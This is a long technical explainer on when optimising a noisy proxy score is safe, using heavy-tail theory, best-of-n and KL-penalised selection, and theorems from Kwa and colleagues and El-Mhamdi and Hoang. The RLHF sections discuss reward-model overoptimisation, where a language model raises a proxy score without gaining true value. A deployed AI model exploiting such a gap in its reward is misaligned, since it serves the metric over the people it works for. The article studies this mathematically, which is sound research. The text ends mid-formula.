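# Light-tailed and heavy-tailed error: when it is safe to optimise a noisy objective

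## What are light and heavy tails, and what does it mean to optimise a noisy score?

Optimising a noisy objective means choosing among options by a score that equals what the chooser wants plus some error. People do this when they act on grades, ratings or forecasts, and engineers do it when they train a machine on a learned measure of quality. How well it works under strong selection depends on the tail of the error, which describes how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets very large. If the probability falls quickly, the top-scoring options are also good ones, but if it falls slowly enough, they may be no better than options picked at random.

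Suppose a shop owner hires a salesperson by comparing applicants' sales figures from last year. Each figure mixes skill with luck, which might be a busy street, a mild winter, or a single customer who refitted a whole hotel chain. With three applicants, the owner will usually do well to choose the one with the highest figure. With thirty thousand, the top applicant has had either extraordinary skill or extraordinary luck, and the owner cannot tell which. The general worry is known as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be ..." The law comes from economics, and *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) traces this wording to a 1997 article on auditing in British universities.

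An adage cannot tell the shop owner how far to trust the figures. For that, the relation between the measure and the goal needs a definite form, and the simplest is a sum:

U = V + X

Here V is the true value, which is what the chooser cares about (also called utility, goal or gold reward). X is the error, and U is the proxy score, the only one of the three that the chooser sees. The options come from a reference distribution, the distribution of options before any selection. For the shop owner, this is the pool of applicants. The basic model assumes that V and X are independent, so across the whole pool skilled applicants are no luckier than unskilled ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same sum as the simplest example of "regressional Goodhart", the loss that arises because selecting on a noisy score partly selects for noise.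 Kwa and colleagues base several theorems on the basic model, although they expect real errors to violate independence.

### How fast a tail falls

The tail function of X is the probability that X exceeds a level x, written F̄(x) = Pr(X > x). Only the right-hand tail matters much here, because a large negative error can cause a good option to be missed but cannot give a bad one the top score.

The standard definitions stand in a textbook, Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013), *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*. X is light-tailed if the average of e^(λX) is finite for at least one positive λ, and heavy-tailed if that average is infinite for every positive λ. An equivalent test uses the tail function directly: X is light-tailed exactly when F̄(x) stays below some decreasing exponential, C·e^(−λx), and heavy-tailed when no such exponential bounds it. (Kwa and colleagues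 ask for slightly more, that e^(λx)·F̄(x) should actually tend to infinity for every λ. The two versions disagree only about tails that fall in irregular jumps.)

Three distributions make the difference concrete. The power law in the last row has the tail function x⁻³ for x above 1.

| Distribution of the error | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |
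| Exponential with rate 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Power law with index 3 | 1 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

All three distributions have a standard deviation close to 1 (0.87 for the power law), so their variances barely distinguish them. But doubling the level from 10 to 20 divides the chance of exceeding it by 8 under the power law, by about 22,000 under the exponential, and by a 66-digit number under the normal.

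The hazard rate describes the same thing locally. It is the density of X at x divided by the tail function at x, r(x) = f(x)/F̄(x), and it gives the relative rate at which the tail is falling at that point. For the exponential it is constant. For the standard normal it rises roughly linearly with x, and for a power law with index a it is a/x, which falls towards zero. Foss and colleagues show that a distribution is heavy-tailed if its hazard rate tends to zero and light-tailed if its hazard rate stays above some positive number. In the shop owner's example, among applicants whose luck was worth at least 10 units, the share whose luck was worth at least 11 is about one in 40,000 under normal luck, 37% under exponential luck, and 75% under the power law.

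The formal line between light and heavy puts the exponential on the same side as the normal. For the theory of selection that is too coarse, because the exponential is a boundary case with behaviour of its own. It is better to look at the ratio F̄(x+1)/F̄(x) for large x and to keep three classes:

- Lighter than exponential: the ratio tends to 0. The normal belongs here, and an error with a fixed upper bound behaves in the same way.
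- Exponential: the ratio tends to a constant strictly between 0 and 1.
- Heavier than exponential: the ratio tends to 1, so that one more unit of error costs almost nothing in probability. Foss and colleagues call such distributions long-tailed, and in practice nearly every heavy-tailed distribution is one.

The Weibull family includes examples of all of them. Its tail function is exp(−x^k), which is heavier than exponential for k below 1, exponential at k = 1, and lighter for k above 1.

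Power laws are the heaviest tails in common use. If F̄(x) falls like x^(−a), then a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. The m-th moment, which is the average of X^m, is finite for m below a and infinite otherwise. A power law with index 2 or less therefore has infinite variance, and one with index 1 or less has no finite mean (the Cauchy distribution, with index 1, is the usual example). The lognormal, whose logarithm is normal, and the Weibull with k below 1 are also heavy-tailed, but their tails fall faster than any power law, so all their moments are finite.

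These statements describe limits, so an error's behaviour at moderate levels can be misleading. A Weibull error with k = ½ exceeds 10 about 4% of the time, roughly forty times as often as the power law in the table, and the power law overtakes it only at about 290. Any quantity with an upper bound is, strictly speaking, light-tailed, including the score of any model that accepts only finitely many inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore call an error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over the range it covers.

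### Where a large sum comes from

Since the score is a sum, much depends on how sums of independent draws become large. Wierman illustrates this in *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers* with a group of fifty students. If they report their heights and the total is about 300 feet, probably a good many of them are a little over six feet tall. Wierman calls this pattern a conspiracy. If they report their Instagram followers and the total is 1,025,000, probably one of them is a celebrity with a million followers and the rest have ordinary accounts. Wierman calls this pattern a catastrophe.

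Comparing the ways two independent draws can add up to 20 shows why. Under the standard normal, the joint density of a pair (x, y) is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2). An even split of 10 and 10 has x² + y² = 200, while a split of 20 and 0 has 400, so the even split is e^100 times as likely, a factor of about 10⁴³. The normal density falls so fast that two moderately unusual draws are far more likely than one very unusual draw with the same total. Under the power law with index 3, the density falls like x⁻⁴, and a lopsided split is more likely than an even one, with 19 and 1 about 770 times as likely as 10 and 10. The exponential is the boundary between these two cases. Its joint density depends only on x + y, so every split of a given total is equally likely.

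Foss and colleagues work this out for the Weibull family. Given that two draws add up to d, they plot the first draw's share of the total for d = 10 and d = 25. The share clusters around one half when k = 2, is uniform between 0 and 1 when k = 1, and clusters near 0 and 1 when k = ½. As d grows, the share approaches one half for k above 1, and either 0 or 1 with equal probability for k below 1. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay that preceded the paper by Kwa and colleagues, describes the same contrast geometrically. On a plot of all pairs (x, y), the lines of equal probability bulge outwards for tails lighter than exponential and bend inwards for heavier ones.

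Subexponential distributions are the heavy-tailed distributions regular enough for this single-large-draw behaviour to hold exactly in the limit. For positive variables the definition is

Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X₁ > x) → 2 as x → ∞

where X₁ and X₂ are independent draws. The 2 has a simple meaning. There are two draws, either of which can exceed x by itself, and no other route to a large sum contributes anything noticeable. Light tails usually give a very different answer. For the exponential with rate 1 the ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit, and for two standard normal draws it is already about 10¹¹ at x = 10, nearly all of it from pairs in which neither draw reaches 10. Foss and colleagues call the result for subexponential variables the principle of a single big jump, and they describe heavy-tailed distributions that lack the property as "distinctly pathological". Power laws, the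 lognormal and the heavy-tailed Weibull all have it.

In the sum U = V + X, V is an option's value and X is the error, and the two usually have different distributions. How much the selected options are worth depends on whether a high score comes from both V and X or entirely from one of them.

### Three models of optimisation

Threshold selection keeps every option whose proxy score exceeds a level t. The shop owner shortlists everyone who sold more than t, then picks from the shortlist at random. Raising t shrinks q, the fraction of the reference distribution that scores above t, and a smaller q means more optimisation pressure.

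Best-of-n draws n options from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Programs that use language models often do this, generating n answers to a question and showing the user only the top-scoring one. Gao and colleagues used values of n as high as 60,000.

To put q and n on one scale, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of the new distribution P from the reference distribution Q:

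KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y))

The sum over all options y is the average, under P, of the log of how much more likely P makes each option than Q does. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat, and it is zero when P and Q are the same. Threshold selection that keeps the top fraction q makes every surviving option 1/q times as likely as before, so the average log ratio is log(1/q). This is 0.69 nats for keeping the better half and 6.9 nats for keeping the top thousandth.

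Best-of-n takes a little more work. Give each option a rank u between 0 and 1, the fraction of the reference distribution that scores below it. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n·u^(n−1). A random option's rank has density 1, which makes n·u^(n−1) also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies the probability of an option at rank u. The average of the log of that factor is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log u, and the average of log u under best-of-n is −1/n. Hence

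KL(best-of-n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

which is nearly one nat less than keeping the top 1/n would cost. At n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats and at n = 60,000 it is 10. The derivation assumes that ties never occur. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that in general the formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n grows. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice.

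Both formulas depend only on ranks, not on the shape of the score's distribution, so the same pressure can produce very different scores. Ten nats of threshold selection keeps the top 1 in 22,000. The threshold is then 3.9 if scores are standard normal, 10 if they are exponential with rate 1, and 28 if they follow the power law with index 3.

A chooser can also set no cut-off at all and look for the new distribution P that maximises

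E_P[U] − β · KL(P‖Q)

where E_P[U] is the average proxy score under P and β is the price of a nat. Lowering β raises the pressure. The solution, as Beirami and colleagues recall, is an exponential tilting of the reference: P(y) is proportional to Q(y)·e^(U(y)/β). If U is standard normal under Q, tilting moves its mean from 0 to 1/β and costs 1/(2β²) nats, so twice the gain in score costs four times the divergence. The tilted distribution exists only if the average of e^(U/β) under Q is finite, and this is the very average that separates light tails from heavy ones. For an exponential score with rate 1 it is finite only while β is above 1, and for a heavy-tailed score it is infinite at every β. A close relative of the penalty is a cap. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, maximise the proxy score subject to a KL budget K, and they prove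 that when true values are normal with standard deviation σ, no method can raise the average true value by more than σ√(2K).

KL belongs to the family of Rényi divergences. The Rényi divergence of order α is log(Σ P(y)^α · Q(y)^(1−α)) / (α − 1), which approaches KL as α tends to 1 and gives more weight to large probability ratios as α increases. For threshold selection, every order gives the same value, log(1/q), because P(y)/Q(y) is the same for every surviving option. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the bound log(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1))/(α − 1), which is 10.3 nats at order 2 and n = 60,000, compared with 10 for KL.

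The KL penalty became prominent through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for making language models behave as people want. Engineers start from a base model, which serves as the reference distribution, and ask people to compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences by giving each answer a single number. They usually assume, following Bradley and Terry, that a person prefers answer i to answer j with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)/s)), where R is the reward of an answer and s measures how noisy the person's choices are. Finally, they adjust the language model step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely, usually with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the base model. They can also leave the base model unchanged and apply best-of-n. Either way, the reward model's score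 is U, what people want is V, and X is the gap between them, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to insufficient data, human biases and other factors.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They point out that a model can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without changing the score, so they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* adds that best-of-n is more efficient when the KL is small but becomes impractical when it is large, because each additional nat of KL multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7.

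## Why does the tail of the error decide what hard selection achieves?

Suppose two people apply to work for the shop owner. One has average skill (V = 0) and the other has skill worth one more unit of sales (V = 1). The owner shortlists everyone who sold more than 11 units, so the average applicant needs luck above 11 and the better one needs luck above 10. From the shares given earlier, the better applicant is about 40,000 times as likely to make the shortlist under normal luck, 2.7 times under exponential luck and 1.33 times under the power law.

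Now the owner raises the bar to 101. The factor becomes about 4 × 10⁴³ under normal luck, stays at 2.7 under exponential luck, and shrinks to 1.03 under the power law. Under the power law, a very high bar hardly distinguishes the two applicants, because anyone lucky enough to clear 100 has a good chance of clearing 101.

The same reasoning works for any pool. An option with true value v passes the threshold t when its error exceeds t − v. Since V and X are independent, this happens with probability F̄(t − v), where F̄ is the tail function of the error. Among the survivors, then, the density of V is its original density f_V(v) multiplied by F̄(t − v) and rescaled so that the total is one. Dividing by the constant F̄(t) changes nothing and gives each true value a convenient weight:

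w(v) = F̄(t − v) / F̄(t)

An option with v = 0 has weight 1, and better options have larger weights. How much larger depends on how far the tail function falls between t − v and t. The hazard rate r(x) is the relative rate of that fall, so the logarithm of w(v) is the integral of r from t − v to t. If the hazard rate changes little over that stretch,

w(v) ≈ e^(r(t)·v)

Selecting on the score therefore tilts the distribution of true value exponentially, and the strength of the tilt is the error's hazard rate r(t) near the threshold t. The chooser sets t, but the error's distribution determines how r(t) changes with it. If r(t) rises with t, harder selection favours good options more strongly. If r(t) falls to zero, the weights all approach 1, and the distribution of true value among the survivors approaches that of the whole pool.

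If r(t) converges to λ as t grows, and V's own tail is thin enough, the average true value of the survivors tends to E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]. This limit equals E[V], the average before selection, when λ = 0, and rises towards the top of V's range as λ increases.

### Three derivations with a normal true value

The results in this subsection are derivations from the weight formula, with V standard normal throughout. The survivors' density is proportional to e^(−v²/2)·F̄(t − v). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero shows that the density peaks where

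v = r(t − v)

The typical true value among the survivors equals the hazard rate of the error, evaluated at the gap between that true value and the selection threshold.

**Normal error with variance 1.** For large x the hazard rate is close to x, so the equation becomes v ≈ t − v, and v ≈ t/2. For options that score exactly t, E[V | U = t] is exactly t/2, because V and X have the same distribution and their averages given U = t must add up to t. Threshold selection does slightly better, because most survivors score a little above t. At t = 10 their average true value is 5.1. Each further point of score adds half a point of true value on average. With unequal variances the fraction is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), which stays the same however hard the chooser selects.

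If the error is exponential with rate λ, its hazard rate is λ everywhere, and for v below t the survivors' density is proportional to e^(−v²/2 + λv). Completing the square shows that this is proportional to e^(−(v − λ)²/2), a normal curve with mean λ and variance 1. As t grows, the survivors' average true value therefore levels off at λ. When error and value have the same standard deviation, λ is 1, so even the strictest selection raises the average only to one standard deviation above the pool's mean, or about the 84th percentile. Doubling the error's standard deviation halves this limit.

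**Power-law error with index 3.** Here r(x) = 3/x, so the average is about 3/t. It is 0.3 at t = 10 and 0.03 at t = 100. (For options that score exactly t it is about 4/t, because the density of a power law falls by one more power than its tail function.)

The same threshold applies very different selection pressure in the three cases, so it is fairer to compare them at the same fraction kept. Each cell gives the survivors' average proxy score, then their average true value.

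| Error | Top 1 in 1,000 | Top 1 in a million | Top 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 4.8 and 2.4 | 7.0 and 3.5 | 8.7 and 4.4 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 8.4 and 1.0 | 15 and 1.0 | 22 and 1.0 |
| Power law, index 3 | 15 and 0.31 | 150 and 0.03 | 1,500 and 0.003 |

The row with the highest scores has the lowest true value. Under the power law, each further thousandfold increase in selectivity multiplies the average score by ten and divides the average true value by ten. The true value does rise at first, at selection pressures lower than those in the table.

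El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive the same exponential plateau for a true value spread evenly between 0 and 1 instead of normally distributed. They trace it to the memoryless property of the exponential, which means that an error already known to exceed x exceeds it by 1/λ on average, whatever x is. In their case the gains stop completely once the threshold t reaches 1. Every option then needs a positive error to pass, so raising t further divides every option's chance of passing by the same factor. With λ = 10, the chooser reaches this point when keeping the top 10% of options, and the average true value of those kept stays at 0.90 however much further t rises.

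### Independent error cannot push the average below its starting level

In all three cases the survivors are at least as good on average as the pool. This holds for every distribution of value and error, as long as the two are independent and V has a finite mean. The weight w(v) never decreases as v increases, since a better option needs less luck. Writing the survivors' average in terms of the weight gives

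E[V | U > t] = E[V·w(V)] / E[w(V)] = E[V] + Cov(V, w(V)) / E[w(V)]

It remains to show that the covariance is never negative. Suppose we draw a second option, with true value V′, from the same pool. The covariance equals half the average of (V − V′)·(w(V) − w(V′)). Since w never decreases as true value rises, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so their product and its average are never negative.

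*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a set of proofs that Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa published in May 2023, reaches the same conclusion by fixing the error first. An option with error x passes the threshold t when V > t − x, and learning that V exceeds some level never lowers its expected value. This holds for every x, so it also holds on average across the options that pass.

The covariance argument works whenever an option's chance of selection rises with its score, so it covers best-of-n as well as thresholds. It also holds with "V exceeds c" in place of V, so selected options are at least as likely as those in the pool to exceed any given level of V.

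So the worst that hard selection with independent error can do is return the chooser to the starting level. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought "catastrophic" was the wrong word for this outcome, and worried that an AI company might read the theorem as proof that optimising a bad proxy does no harm. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a network completely losing an old skill while learning a new one. They added that a company whose alignment training leaves its model no better aligned than the base model has failed at its aim. They also suggested that, for a very capable system, the starting level might be better pictured as the system putting the world into a random state, which would be a disaster.

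The floor depends on independence. If large errors occur mainly among bad options, w(v) can be higher for low v than for high v, and selection can then do serious damage.

### When heavy-tailed error cancels the gain

The derivation for the power law used one particular error and one particular value. Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues gives general conditions under which E[V | X + V ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t grows:

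- V and X are independent.
- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X, in the sense that t^p·F̄_V(t)/F̄_X(t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

(The proof also assumes that V has a density, which they expect to be unnecessary.)

The last condition requires V's tail to be lighter than X's by more than a factor of t. To see why, suppose that one in every t survivors passed the threshold because of a high true value, with an ordinary error. Their share would shrink to zero as t grew, but each would have a true value of about t, so together they would add roughly t × 1/t = 1 to the average true value at every threshold. If V is light-tailed and X is subexponential, the condition holds automatically, because F̄_V falls at least as fast as some exponential and X's tail falls more slowly than every exponential. The theorem therefore always applies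 when the true value is normal and the error is power-law, lognormal or heavy-tailed Weibull. The condition is restrictive only when the true value is heavy-tailed too.

An exercise in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows why it matters that the error is subexponential and not merely heavy-tailed. Let V be standard normal and let X equal 2ⁿ with probability 2/3ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This error is very heavy-tailed, but it takes only widely separated values, so its tail falls in steps. If the threshold t is 2ⁿ + 10, an option with error 2ⁿ needs a true value above 10 to pass, so almost all selected options have a larger error, and their average true value is close to zero. If the threshold is 2ⁿ + 0.4, many options with error 2ⁿ pass, but only those with V above 0.4, which raises the average to about 0.44. As t grows, the average keeps swinging between these levels instead of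 converging. A subexponential tail has no such steps because it becomes flat over any fixed distance.

The proof of Theorem 5 starts from the weight w(v). The survivors' average is the integral of v·f_V(v)·w(v) divided by the integral of f_V(v)·w(v), and the proof must show that the numerator tends to E[V] and the denominator to 1. To do this, Kwa and colleagues choose a cut-off h(t) that grows without limit, but slowly enough that F̄_X(t − h(t))/F̄_X(t) tends to 1, and use it to divide the possible true values into four regions. One example has normal V, power-law X with index 3, t = 100 and h = 10.

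**Very bad options, with v below −h,** need an error above t + h, and their weight is less than 1. Since V has a finite mean, the contribution to that mean from values below −h shrinks to zero as h grows. In the example, a standard normal falls below −10 with probability about 8 × 10⁻²⁴.

**Ordinary options**, with v between −h and h, make up nearly all options and nearly all survivors. The tail of X is so flat around t that a slightly better option is barely more likely to survive. In the example, the weight ranges only from 0.94 to 1.06 for true values between −2 and 2. Selection therefore leaves the distribution of true values in this region almost unchanged, and the average over the region tends to E[V].

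**Good options with some help from the error (v between h and t − h).** These options pass only if both V and X exceed h. The principle of a single big jump makes this combination rare, because the chance that two draws from X both exceed h and add up to more than t becomes negligible compared with F̄_X(t). But these options can have true values of nearly t, so their share among the survivors has to fall faster than 1/t. The lighter tail of V provides the extra factor needed.

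The estimate for this region works only if h also grows fast enough, a requirement missing from the lemma that Kwa and colleagues use. If V is light-tailed and X is a power law, a lognormal or a heavy-tailed Weibull, h can be a small power of t, which grows fast enough for this region and slowly enough for the others.

**Excellent options**, those with v above t − h, pass with little or no help from the error. Their weights can be as large as 1/F̄_X(t), which is a million in the example. But a standard normal exceeds 90 with probability below 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰, so their contribution is negligible even with that weight. In general, this region contributes at most about t·F̄_V(t) plus the integral of F̄_V beyond t, all divided by F̄_X(t). Because p is greater than 1, both terms tend to zero.

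The same estimates apply to the denominator below h. Above h, every true value v eventually exceeds 1, so removing the factor v makes the integral smaller.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an animation of the survivors' distribution of V as the threshold t rises from −5 to 150. The density of X falls like e^(−2√x), and that of V falls like e^(−v^0.8). Most of the distribution stays where it was before selection, while the excellent options form a separate spike near v = t that shrinks as t rises.

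### When the error's tail is light enough

Theorem 6, the counterpart, has fewer conditions. If V and X are independent, V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) tends to 0, then E[V | X + V > t] grows without limit. The theorem places no further condition on the tail of V.

For an error that can never exceed some level B, the result is obvious, since every survivor must have a true value above t − B. The general proof replaces this certainty with a comparison of odds. Pick any level c. An option with V below c needs an error above t − c, while one with V above c + 1 can pass with an error of only t − c − 1. Among the survivors, the ratio of options below c to options above c + 1 is therefore at most

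[F̄_X(t − c) / F̄_X(t − c − 1)] × [Pr(V < c) / Pr(V > c + 1)]

The second factor may be enormous, but it does not depend on t, and the first factor tends to zero by assumption. So for any c, the mediocre options eventually become arbitrarily rare relative to the good ones.

The few remaining options below c could still be bad enough to drag the average down, so the proof also needs a lower bound on their average value. Let q be the average of V over all options below c before selection. Selection favours the better ones among them, so their average afterwards is at least q. Once the ratio is below 1/(c − q), the options above c + 1 outweigh those below c, and the overall average exceeds c. This holds for any c, so the average grows without bound.

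With standard normal V and X, c = 2 and t = 10, the pool contains 724 times as many options with true value below 2 as above 3. Multiplying by the first factor, 0.00049, gives a ratio of at most 0.35. The proof requires a ratio below 0.49, so the average true value is guaranteed to be above 2. This guarantee is loose, since the actual average is 5.1, but the upper bound on the ratio falls quickly as t increases, reaching 0.00002 at t = 20.

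This theorem needs more than a light-tailed error. An exponential error is light-tailed, but its ratio F̄_X(t + 1)/F̄_X(t) stays at e^(−λ) as t grows. Raising the threshold then removes good and mediocre options at the same rate, so the average stays on the plateau.

Comparing tail probabilities one unit apart can fail to show that a tail is light if the tail falls in steps. Suppose the error is always a multiple of 100, and the probability of 100n falls roughly like e^(−n!). This tail is far lighter than a normal one, but it is flat between multiples, so the ratio of tail probabilities one unit apart is usually 1. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* points out that the unit is arbitrary and that the proof works with any other fixed distance. A distance of 101 is enough for this error.

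### Where the result came from

Thomas and Kwa published *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* on 9 May 2023 and the proofs six days later. In the essay, Thomas recalls first taking Goodhart's law to mean that hard enough optimisation of any imperfectly correlated proxy would fail. He then encountered a mathematical objection, which he credits to Eric Neyman. If the proxy U and the true value V are jointly normal with mean zero, then E[V | U = t] = t·Cov(U, V)/Var(U), a straight line through the origin. Optimising a positively correlated proxy is then inefficient, but a higher U always means a higher expected V. Thomas and Kwa noticed that the straight line depends on the normal distribution, whose tails are much lighter than those of many real quantities.

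Gao and colleagues had already proved that light-tailed error is harmless when it is normal or bounded, and Theorem 6 generalises their result. Neyman's essay *How much do you believe your results?* had described similar behaviour. But an entry on Arbital, an online reference work, noted that nobody had yet written out the exact conditions convincingly, and Thomas and Kwa set out to make progress on that.

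Thomas and Kwa began with the earlier plots of equal-probability lines, restricted to pairs of X and V that sum to at least 6. When the lines bend inwards and the two variables have the same distribution, a high sum comes almost entirely from X or almost entirely from V, with equal probability. They then shrank V so that its 99th percentile was half that of X. The two outcomes are then no longer equally likely, and in the limit selection increases only the error, X.

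Thomas and Kwa wrote that they had not seen their results in the literature. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, whose paper is dated October 2024, also believed they were the first to establish a mathematical link between Goodhart's law and the tail of the error. Their paper is older than its date suggests. According to a footnote, it stalled while one of them worked at Google, because it named YouTube among the platforms that optimise for engagement, and some reviewers there would accept the passage only if it named other platforms instead. The publication dates therefore don't show who had the idea first.

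Thomas and Kwa measure failure by the average true value of the survivors, while El-Mhamdi and Hoang measure it by the correlation between score and true value among the survivors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation goes to zero and strong if it becomes negative. By their measure, even normal error produces a very weak Goodhart's law.

When true value and error are normally distributed with equal variance, the correlation between score and true value is 0.71 in the whole pool but 0.25 among the top-scoring thousandth. The average true value of that thousandth is still 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, and a stricter threshold would raise it further. The correlation falls because the selected items' scores crowd together just above the threshold, while their true values remain spread out. The average is a better guide than the correlation to how hard to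 select.

A negative correlation between score and true value is still a reason for caution, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain how it arises when true value lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. Options with lower true value need a larger error to pass the threshold t, and the larger the power-law error needed, the more it exceeds that minimum on average. If the tail index is a, options with true value v that pass have an average score of t + (t − v)/(a − 1), which decreases as v increases. With a tail index of 3 and a threshold of 10, the worst options that pass score 15 on average and the best score 14.5. Someone who shortlists the options that pass 10 and then picks the top scorer is therefore selecting very slightly against true value.

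## What changes when the true value is heavy-tailed too?

In the examples so far, the true value was normal or lay between 0 and 1, so an enormous score could only come from an enormous error. Now suppose skill is heavy-tailed too, and a few applicants in the shop owner's pool are each a hundred times as skilled as an ordinary one. A huge sales figure could then come from either great skill or a large error, and which is more likely depends on which has the heavier tail.

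The table shows how the survivors' average true value, E[V | U > t], changes as the threshold t rises. It applies when V and X are independent with finite means, V has no upper limit, and any heavy tail is subexponential.

| True value | Light-tailed error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed | Grows without limit if the error's tail is lighter than exponential; an exponential error can hold it at a plateau | Returns to E[V] |
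| Heavy-tailed | Grows without limit | Depends on which tail is heavier, and by how much |

Swapping the two variables in Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues gives the lower left cell. If V is subexponential and X is light-tailed, the average error among the survivors returns to its level in the pool, so nearly all of a very high score is true value. This holds even when the error is exponential, which made the gains level off when the true value was normal. The plateau formula, E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)], no longer applies because both averages are infinite when V is heavy-tailed.

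### Two power laws

Suppose V and X have power-law tails with indices a_V > a_X, so V has the lighter tail. By the principle of a single big jump, an option that passes a very high threshold almost always does so because either V or X alone is very large.

It may have had a large error, which happens with probability of about P(X > t). Its true value is then ordinary and averages E[V]. Or it may have had a large true value, which happens with probability of about P(V > t). Power-law values that exceed t average a_V/(a_V − 1) times t, which is 1.67t for an index of 2.5. Weighting the two groups by their probabilities gives

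E[V | U > t] ≈ [E[V]·P(X > t) + (a_V/(a_V − 1))·t·P(V > t)] / [P(X > t) + P(V > t)]

Since V has the lighter tail, P(V > t) eventually becomes negligible in the denominator, which leaves

E[V | U > t] ≈ E[V] + (a_V/(a_V − 1)) · t · P(V > t)/P(X > t)

The ratio of probabilities falls like t^(−(a_V − a_X)), so the second term behaves like t^(1 − (a_V − a_X)). If the indices differ by more than 1, this term vanishes and the average approaches E[V]. If they differ by less than 1, the term grows without limit, even though the error has the heavier tail. If they differ by exactly 1, the average approaches a constant above E[V]. Theorem 5 requires t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) to vanish for some p above 1. For power laws, this means the indices must differ by more than 1.

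The next table shows this for an error with index 2. Both tail functions have the form x^(−a) for x above 1, and the figures come from the exact integrals.

| Index of V | Average V in the pool | Average V at t = 100 | Average V at t = 10,000 | Share of survivors at t = 100 with V above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 99 | 10,000 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 17 | 167 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1% |
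| 4 | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 0.01% |

When the indices are equal, true value and error supply half of the score each. At index 4 the second term of the formula adds only 0.013 at t = 100. (The rest of the small rise comes from the ordinary options, among which selection still slightly favours the better ones.)

In the row for index 2.5, 91% of the survivors at t = 100 have a true value below 50, and they average 1.7, about the same as the pool. The other 9% average 163 and account for nine-tenths of the overall average. If the shop owner hires one person from this shortlist, that person will probably be an ordinary salesperson. But if the owner makes fifty hires from such shortlists, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be exceptional, and that person may be worth more than most of the others put together.

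Raising the threshold to 10,000 widens the difference between these two owners. The average true value rises tenfold, but the share of exceptional survivors falls from 9% to 1%. An owner who hires once is now less likely to find someone exceptional, and one who hires repeatedly needs about 460 hires for the same 99% confidence.

Whenever a_V exceeds a_X, the distribution of true value among the survivors approaches that of the pool, even if the survivors' average true value grows without limit. The average grows only because a shrinking fraction of survivors have increasingly large true values. Someone who cannot use extreme values therefore gains nothing in the limit. For example, if a salesperson can sell no more than the shop has in stock, the owner cares about the smaller of V and some cap c. The survivors' average for this capped value returns to its starting level for every c.

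For lognormal variables, the standard deviations of the logarithms usually decide the outcome. If log V has a smaller standard deviation than log X, however small the difference, the ratio P(V > t)/P(X > t) falls faster than any power of t and the average true value returns to E[V]. If both logarithms have the same standard deviation σ, the medians decide. The ratio then falls roughly like t^(−d), where d = log(median of X / median of V)/σ², and d has the same role as the difference between the indices. With σ = 1, the average returns to E[V] if the error's median is more than 2.7 times the value's, and grows without limit if it is less.

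### The correlation changes sign at the same point

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same pair of power laws, again through the correlation between score and true value among the survivors. They describe each power law by the exponent of its density, γ for the true value and β for the error. Each exponent is one more than the corresponding tail index, so a_V = γ − 1, a_X = β − 1, and a_V − a_X = γ − β. Both exponents must exceed 3 so that the variances are finite.

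Their Theorem 5 distinguishes three cases as the fraction kept, α, shrinks to zero:

- If the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation tends to 1.
- If γ − β lies between 0 and 2, the correlation tends to zero like −C·α^((γ − β)/(2(β − 1))), with a further factor for the size of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the constant C is positive, which would make the correlation negative.
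- If γ − β exceeds 2, the correlation is negative and tends to zero like −α^(1/(β − 1)).

The claim about C is wrong for half of its range. In terms of tail indices, C has the same sign as

(a_V/(a_V − 1))·(a_X/(a_X − 1)) − a_V/(a_V − 2)

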